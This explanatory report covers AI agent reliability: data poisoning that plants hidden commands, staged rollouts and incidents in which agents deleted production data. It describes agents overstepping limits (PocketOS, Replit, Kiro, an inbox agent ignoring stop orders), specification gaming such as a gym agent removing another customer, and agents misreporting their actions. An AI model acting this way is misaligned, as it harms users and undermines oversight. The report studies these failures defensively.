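An attacker also has to get the documents past the filters developers use to clean their data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances of doing this with comments posted on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the remaining filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%.

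At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible for automated spam. Planting 500,000 would take about 385 million pages. The estimate covers only comments, and an attacker with other ways to publish might do better. Still, it suggests that far more people could carry out the gibberish attack than could achieve the 92.7% result.

The studies disagree about what happens in larger models. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that post-training removed more of the effect as models grew. Hu and colleagues, who planted a hidden command, found the opposite. The difference may come from the behaviour each team planted. Neither team tested a model near the size of the leading ones. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, which doesn't require finding the poison.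 If the utility's pump agent can only set pump speeds within fixed limits, a hidden instruction to download a script will fail.

### New standing instructions for Grok

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that their software adds to each conversation. An edit requires no retraining and can take effect for every user at once.

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, began praising Adolf Hitler and making antisemitic remarks. In a public apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the code that prepared Grok's instructions and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The update, which was live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions telling Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering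 and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and to repeat the extremist views of the users it was replying to. The company removed the old code.

None of these instructions asked for hate speech, and a reviewer reading them individually might have approved them all. The problem came from combining them with hostile posts, so xAI would have needed to test the instructions on such posts to catch it. Two months earlier, the company had blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for other offensive replies and promised stricter reviews, which evidently did not stop the July update.

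### When an honest update goes wrong

A well-intended update can do as much damage as an attack. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting activated the old function on the eighth server.

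When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function, Power Peg. It was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, so the server kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Its staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. The Commission fined Knight $12 million.

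The security company CrowdStrike caused a much wider failure on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software uses machine learning, among other methods, to protect computers from attack, and it runs in the most privileged part of Windows. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, a new file of detection rules required Falcon to examine 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so neither the tests nor previous releases had exposed the mismatch.

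CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them individually. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and told investors that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent $170 million on the recovery. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not files of detection rules, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once.

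AI had a more direct part in the outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists which features of web traffic to consider, and Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes to keep up with new bots. According to the company's report, published the same day, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began returning duplicate entries. The duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200 features, and the program that reads it crashed on Cloudflare's servers around the world.

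Visitors began seeing error pages at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare restored most traffic by 14:30, after replacing the file with an older one, and all its systems by 17:06. It gave no figure for the cost. Some customers used an older version of the software that did not crash, but the model rated every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots could turn away real people. The model had not changed in either case. The faulty input file spread because the system routinely accepted a new one every five minutes.

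### Staged rollout and rollback

Staged rollout means releasing an update to a few machines first, and to the rest only if nothing breaks. Suppose the pump agent's vendor has 10,000 installations and an update that would crash 2% of them. If it updates them all at once, 200 agents will crash.

The vendor could instead update 100 installations, wait a day, extend the update to 1,000, wait another day and then update the rest. The chance that none of the first 100 crashes is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the vendor has about an 87% chance of seeing the fault on the first day.

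| Stage | Installations updated so far | Expected crashes if the rollout gets this far | Chance of no crash so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 2 | 13% |
| Day 2 | 1,000 | 20 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Day 3 | 10,000 | 200 | Practically zero |

If the vendor stops the rollout at the first stage in which a crash occurs, it would see about 4.4 crashes on average, compared with 200. This average comes from 2 expected crashes on the first day, plus a 13% chance of continuing to the next stage, where another 18 are expected. The drawback is that the last 9,000 customers must wait two days for the update.

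This calculation assumes that the fault is visible. The CrowdStrike fault would have been, since the computers crashed almost immediately. But the LiteLLM malware was meant to work silently, and a backdoor's trigger may never occur during the trial, so both could pass through every stage. The first group to receive the update also has to resemble the rest, or a fault may appear only at the end.

An update can also cause harm when only some machines have received it. Knight's loss came from one server that ran different code from the other seven. At Cloudflare, engineers were introducing the database change gradually, so the query produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The errors came and went, and staff at first suspected an attack. A vendor therefore has to check which version each machine has and whether old and new versions can run side by side.

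Rollback, or returning to the previous version, worked at Cloudflare because engineers had a good file ready and could still reach their servers. CrowdStrike could withdraw its bad file but couldn't send the correction to computers that kept crashing. Knight's attempted rollback increased its losses. Deleting the compromised LiteLLM versions could not recover the stolen keys, so customers had to replace all their keys.

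Customers can also delay updates themselves. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that blocks any package published within the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the poisoned LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked in less than three hours. The delay gives researchers time to examine a new release, but customers who wait rely on someone else to find the problem.

### When waiting is more dangerous

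Delaying an update keeps customers on the old version, and attackers may know its flaws. PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, had this problem in October 2026, when its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an outsider take over a server without logging in.

Fear of a bad update had already delayed the repair. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash a server or requiring changes to many add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the work stalled repeatedly over months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure". The repair became urgent on 11 August 2026, when a researcher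 at the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault.

News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the developers published the fixes the next day. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October in its decoy servers' records. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out.

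Most of these attempts seem to have failed. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted about 209,000 attempts on the security company's own sensors, of which only two succeeded, both that day. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported real victims too, with 24 firewalls compromised. In hindsight, many websites could have waited two days without harm, but nobody could have known that on 21 October. According to *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), one researcher broke into a deliberately unpatched server in about 19 hours.

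The pump agent's vendor would face the same choice if its update closed a security hole. Suppose attackers break into 1% of unpatched installations each day. The two-day staged rollout leaves 9,900 installations open on the first day and 9,000 on the second, so it allows about 189 break-ins. Staging prevents about 196 crashes if the update is faulty and none if it is sound. If a crash and a break-in are equally bad, the vendor should stage the rollout only if it is at least 97% sure the update is faulty, and in that case it shouldn't release the update at all. If attackers break into only 0.01% a day, staging allows about two break-ins and is worthwhile if more than about one update in a hundred has such a fault.

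How quickly to install an update therefore depends on whether attackers are already using the security flaw it fixes. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating packages, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default. Customers can sometimes avoid the choice by switching off the vulnerable system until they have tested the fix, as many website owners did in October. A utility can't shut down its pumps as easily, but it could disconnect the agent and have staff run the pumps by hand.

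A fast fix may also be incomplete. On 19 November, PHP's developers patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Customers who had updated in October had to update again.

Some of the delay in October came from practical problems rather than caution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether it had installed. Deniz secured more than 300 websites within 24 hours, helped by an existing list of the version on each server and by tools that could update the servers automatically.

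## Why do AI systems misread instructions that seemed clear?

An instruction can seem clear to the person giving it because that person already knows what it leaves out. A supervisor who tells an engineer to "restart the old pump" may know which pump that is from having walked past it that morning. An AI agent has only the words, whatever it can look up and what its model learned in training. If something is missing, the model often fills the gap with a plausible guess and carries on.

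The pump agent at the hypothetical utility could go wrong in six ways, some of which overlap.

| What goes wrong | Instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction leaves something open | "Shut down the faulty pump" | Finds two pumps with faults and stops the one that supplies the hospital |
| The speaker takes context for granted | "Reset the controllers", meaning the test copies | Resets the live controllers |
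| The agent satisfies the wording and defeats the purpose | "Get low-pressure alarms down to zero" | Lowers the pressure at which the alarm sounds |
| An earlier restriction drops out | "Don't touch station 4", typed on Monday | Changes station 4 on Thursday |
| Two instructions conflict | "Keep every tank above half full" and "Run no pumps at peak hours" | Obeys the second and lets a tank run down without telling anyone |
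| A unit or decimal is wrong | "Set the pressure to 60", meaning pounds per square inch | Sets it to 60 bar, more than 14 times as high |

### Satisfying the wording and defeating the purpose

Engineers call it specification gaming when a system achieves a goal as stated but not as intended. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. Security updates often require a restart, so the agent might disable them. Uptime would improve, but the system would become easier to break into. Nobody told the agent to keep installing updates, because any administrator would take that for granted.

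*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), which draws on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes a case in Australia in August 2026. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant running on Anthropic's Claude model, to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which Andrew had not requested. *Avustralya'da yapay zeka, kullanıcısını spor dersine kaydetmek için başka birini listeden sildi* (Demir, 2026) adds that this customer was ahead of Andrew in the queue and that the agent could not restore the booking.

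The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming. The early booking fits that description well, since the agent got Andrew a place by ignoring a limit he hadn't mentioned. The removal is harder to explain. It would have moved Andrew up the queue, but according to Demir the agent's stated reason was to "test its capabilities". A language model generates this kind of explanation after the event, as it does any other text, so the explanation is not evidence of what caused the action.

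### Guessing what the instruction left out

Maintenance work on live computer systems is a common source of underspecified instructions, which leave open something the result depends on. An engineer might tell an agent to delete "the old release" when there are three. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do next, using 69 routine jobs with 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 prompts in total. For each job, the system and the correct action stayed the same, but the wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared production one.

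The researchers tested five combinations of agent software and model, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, and let the agents act without approval. The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than the job required, in 27 to 46% of all runs. Among the runs in which they acted, the range was 56 to 68%.

How precisely the instruction identified its target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with only 9% when it used the vaguest descriptions, which matched several objects. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents went ahead, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. Ji and colleagues see the same kind of gap behind an agent's deletion of a production database at the software company PocketOS. Their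 tasks are simplified versions of real work, and two of their three models are small, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a leading model would go wrong in practice.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, then made the goal, context or restrictions ambiguous or left them out. They paired each of five models with four agent programs, producing 20,160 runs.

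| Instruction | Agent finished the task | Agent kept to the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restriction ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restriction missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When an instruction leaves out the goal, the omission is easy to notice because the job usually doesn't get done. When it leaves out a restriction, the agent finishes the job as often as it does with the full instruction but breaks the rule, so a supervisor who checks only the result will see nothing wrong. The zero in the last row is partly a product of the test, since an agent can hardly obey a rule it hasn't been told. But the agents nearly always followed the restrictions when the instruction stated them.

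The newest models also do worse with everyday wording. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 browser tasks such as ordering food and sending email. Another AI model played 44 invented users, who rewrote each task in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones. On average, the nine models met 68.9% of the requirements with the original wording and 44.1% with the users' wording. Every model's score fell, by between 28% and 45%.

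Some of that drop is due to the scoring. In 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent stopped because the user asked it to, and the checker counted this as a failure. In 59.9%, the agent attempted what the user asked for but got it wrong.

### Restrictions that disappear during a long session

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software usually performs compaction: it asks the model to summarise the work so far, deletes the original conversation and continues from the summary. If the summary omits a restriction, the agent no longer has it.

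This probably happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw to check her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Her screenshots show it running commands to delete old emails while she typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW". She ran to her computer to stop it.

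Yue's explanation fits the events, but the screenshots do not include the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Poltorak's *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave* says the cause is not entirely clear. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, because she sent those later. Accounts of the damage differ. Poltorak writes that the agent "came close to deleting" a batch of emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, says it deleted hundreds. Yue's description of watching it delete her inbox supports the OECD's version.

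Experiments show that compaction often loses restrictions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

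The loss is hard to notice because the agent's work may not suffer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the researchers triggered compaction. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. They cite an earlier experiment, mostly on open-weight models (those anyone can download), in which restrictions much like Yue's survived compaction only about 17% of the time.

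A model can lose safety rules when it summarises its context, even if the prompt tells it to keep them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with such a prompt. The model kept 53% of the rules after one round of summarising and 10% after five.

A safer method is to store the rules outside the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* notes that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents effectively survive compaction. But in a long conversation, a model may also give less weight to a rule that is still there, which *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes from deletion. Taking away the agent's permission to delete email would deal with both problems.

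### Disobeying an explicit order

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems. The agent could evidently still change the database, so the freeze worked only if the agent followed it.

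The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, and that it had violated an order to wait for human approval. This is weak evidence of why it issued the command, because the model had no reliable record of what had led it to do so, and being asked about a disaster encourages an apologetic story. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he then recovered the data himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, another AI-generated entry, refers to permanent data loss, which conflicts with Fortune's account.

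The cause remains unknown. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a "planning-only" mode and automatic separation of development and production databases. Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent misreads or ignores an instruction.

A model can also recommend one action and then take another. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Just Do It!?*, a study of what they call blind goal-directedness, an agent's tendency to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe, impossible or out of place. They designed 90 computer tasks, some harmful in context, some ambiguous and some contradictory or impossible. In one, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by letting everyone read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting and then applied the insecure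 one.

In another task, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, which is disk space used as extra memory, on a 54-gigabyte disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the request was unrealistic but proceeded because the user had asked for it. When their first attempt failed, some agents tried more powerful commands and sometimes left the test computer unable to start. An engineer would probably have asked whether the user had misplaced a decimal point.

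The nine models, which also included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks on average and completed it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3% of tasks, and that rate fell to 21.1% when Shayegani and colleagues told it to pause and reflect before each step. The researchers had refined each task until it reliably produced this behaviour, so 80.8% is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday work. The models are also more than a year old.

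Agents can also take an instruction as wider permission than anyone meant to give. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had done this with routine instructions.

### Do agents ask when something is missing?

Agents could avoid many of these errors by asking a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do. It used GPT-4o to write vaguer versions of detailed descriptions of 500 real software problems. A simulated user had the full description of each problem and could answer the agent's questions.

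The six models almost never asked for clarification unless the prompt encouraged it. The researchers then gave them a random mix of clear and vague descriptions, with three levels of encouragement. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. With the strongest encouragement, it failed to ask about 18% of the vague descriptions and asked needlessly about 3% of the clear ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when encouraged. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the clear descriptions.

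Asking the user about the vague descriptions helped. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every model to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many.

Newer models ask questions more often, but many of their questions are about the wrong things. In Li and colleagues' test, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the drop in its score.

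Knowing what to ask before starting work is also hard. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of the gaps appeared only as the agent explored. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it had only the task description. It solved 90.7% of those tasks with complete information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4's solve rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. The test was strict because an agent had to fill every gap to pass.

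A question that comes too late may not help either. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 incomplete office tasks each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 was 43% of the way through its actions when it asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through. By then, an agent controlling pumps could have done something it can't undo. Letting the agent investigate with read-only access, then having it ask before its first change, would avoid both problems.

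Trinh and colleagues blame the way developers measure agents. Most tests supply complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that checked. Their experiment suggests that training can help. When they rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it got better at both asking and finishing tasks.

### The cost of asking too often

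Answering an agent's questions takes staff time. Suppose the utility's agent handles 400 repair jobs a day, 40 of them with unclear instructions, and staff take two minutes to answer each question. If the agent behaved like the models in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' test and asked at most one question per job, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Model and prompt | Questions a day | Needless questions | Unclear jobs it guesses at | Staff time |
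|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 0 | 0 | 40 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral prompt | 51 | 29 | 18 | 1.7 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 44 | 11 | 7 | 1.5 hours |
| Llama 3.1, strong encouragement | 372 | 335 | 2 | 12.4 hours |

Llama 3.1 would take up about 11 more hours of staff time a day than Claude Sonnet 4 under strong encouragement, and would catch five more unclear jobs. That could be worthwhile if each wrong guess risked a burst main, but not if it only sent a van to the wrong street. Staff who answer 372 questions may also stop reading them carefully, which would remove much of the benefit. The utility could instead require a question only before dangerous or hard-to-reverse actions.

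### Stating limits, restating the plan and dry runs

The person giving the instruction can prevent some questions by stating what the agent may change. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) gave 128 requests to each of three coding agents, with and without a statement of scope. Without the statement, Claude Code made changes outside the intended scope in 13 tasks, Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24, but none of them did so with it. The statement also raised the share of tasks that ended in the correct state from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

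In an earlier experiment, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the scope and 17.1% when it did not. This suggests that agents follow written limits much better than they work out unwritten ones. But *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits. Andrew probably wouldn't have thought to forbid his agent from removing other gym customers. A short list of what the agent may change is easier to write and also rules out actions nobody thought of.

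Having the agent restate its plan can expose a misunderstanding before it does any damage. If the pump agent writes "I will set pump 3 at station 4, on the live system, to 60 bar", an engineer can spot the wrong system or unit. The plan has to name exact targets and values, because "I will restart the old pump" would reveal neither mistake. The agent may also depart from its plan, as o4-mini did with the confidential files. Software that compares each command with the approved plan would be a more reliable safeguard than the agent's promise to follow it.

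In a dry run, the agent lists the changes it would make without making them. This is useful for deletions, because someone who expected to delete 40 emails can easily see that a list of 4,000 is wrong. Yue had in effect asked for a dry run, but she relied on her wording alone to stop the agent from going further. A water utility could give the agent a key that can read settings but not change them, and have separate software apply the changes after an engineer approves them. But a list of valves to close won't show the pressure surge that closing them together might cause. The engineer would need to test for that in a simulator or on equipment cut off from the water supply.

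## How does a small mistake become a large one?

The damage from a mistake depends on how long the error goes unnoticed, how much the agent can reach, and whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose the utility's agent handles 400 meter readings a day, spread evenly over ten districts, and starts overwriting customers' old readings instead of adding new ones. If someone notices after a day, 400 records are wrong, but after 30 days the total is 12,000. An agent with permission to edit only one district's records would have spoiled 1,200 in the same 30 days. Staff can restore the old readings only if the software keeps earlier versions.

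The agent makes the same mistake in every version of this story. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one error or stolen credential can damage, and they can often shrink it without knowing why an agent goes wrong. The three factors also affect one another. If a deletion takes effect at once, nobody has time to notice, and a slow error may continue until the backups that could have reversed it are gone.

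### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work in the staging system, it ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's API, which software uses to send commands to the service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed storage to be deleted.

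The agent sent a single command that deleted the volume holding the live database, along with the database's backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

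When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two systems shared the volume. As with Replit's agent, this explanation is weak evidence of what caused the command, but it describes the mistake correctly, since the command affected the live system.

Early reports that the data was permanently lost were wrong. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company restored all the customer's data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure.

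Farrant reports in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage still lasted more than 30 hours. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than a day later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Most of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the delay in reaching someone who could restore a copy that had existed all along.

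### Which single change would have saved the data?

The loss happened only because several conditions held at once, and changing any one of them could have prevented or shortened it.

| Condition | Change that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| A credential mismatch blocked the agent's work in staging | The agent stops and asks a person |
| The agent could read a token in an unrelated file | PocketOS keeps tokens where the agent can't open them |
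| A token made for managing domains could also delete storage | The token works only for domains |
| Railway deleted the volume as soon as the request arrived | Railway waits 48 hours, or a person approves through a separate channel |
| The backups disappeared with the data | PocketOS has another copy that it can restore itself |

Getting the agent to stop and ask is the least dependable of these changes. Crane says the agent's instructions already prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, and he concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The other four changes would have worked whatever the model did.

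Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token gave its holder full control. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account because Railway's setup process did not make these options obvious. Railway's version seems more accurate about what was available, but it doesn't fully answer Crane's complaint. A token for managing a live website's domains has to work in production, so even a token limited to one project might still have been able to delete the live volume. Crane asks for tokens that also limit which kinds of action they allow, which would have stopped this command wherever the token worked.

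A confirmation step would have helped only if the agent couldn't complete it. Asking the user to type "DELETE" is a good way to catch a tired engineer's mistake, but an agent can type the word too. Crane therefore wants approval to come through a separate channel, such as a text message.

Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. This was a known feature of the service. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies by quoting the documentation, which says that API deletions have no grace period.

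After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to the backups themselves. A reply to sungkhum in Railway's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the delay for API deletions. Railway also promised to make the choice of token clearer. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

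The delay doesn't cover every deletion. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, later wiped a live database with a command that runs inside the database, as described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command didn't delete the volume, so Railway had no deleted volume to hold for 48 hours. Someone on the forum replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups. The customer pointed to the disaster backups that had saved PocketOS and asked for an engineer to investigate.

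### Did the AI or its permissions cause Amazon's outage?

In December 2025 an AI agent was involved in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, though the company disputes that AI was to blame. The Financial Times based its report on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave such agents the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

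Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the problem was limited to one region and to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

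Both accounts can be true. In its public reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The engineer's misconfigured role explains how a command could reach a live service, and Kiro's choice explains why that command was to delete the environment. If the role had not allowed the deletion, the same choice would have produced an error message instead of an outage.

Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is only partly convincing. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment. But an ordinary script deletes only what someone wrote it to delete, while Kiro reportedly chose the deletion as a way to do its task. To show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make such a choice. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were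 more common with AI tools, but the reported statements include no figures. It is also unclear from them whether someone had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation or had approved the deletion.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production. This is a sensible response because a second engineer could stop a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it.

### One error in a hundred steps

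PocketOS lost its database through one bad command. A long job can also go wrong because later steps build on an error too small for anyone to notice. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, calls these compounding errors and notes that they can build up without the user's knowledge.

If each step of a job independently goes wrong with probability e, all n steps go right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing a 100-step job without error, so it makes at least one mistake in nearly two out of three such jobs.

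If a check after each step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance of finishing all 100 steps without an uncorrected error then rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

| Steps | No checks | Checks catch nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The calculation treats every error as equally bad and assumes that later steps never repair an earlier one, so it is too pessimistic for many jobs. It also assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. This assumption fails when one model performs all the steps, because a model that misunderstands what "station 4" refers to will probably misunderstand it every time.

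Errors that occur together make an error-free job more likely than the formula suggests. In the extreme case, where all 100 steps succeed or fail together, 99% of jobs have no errors and the remaining 1% have a hundred. The greater danger is that a checking agent running on the same model as the worker may misunderstand "station 4" in the same way and approve the mistake. If the checker therefore caught only five errors in ten instead of nine, the chance of an error-free 100-step job would drop from 90% to 61%.

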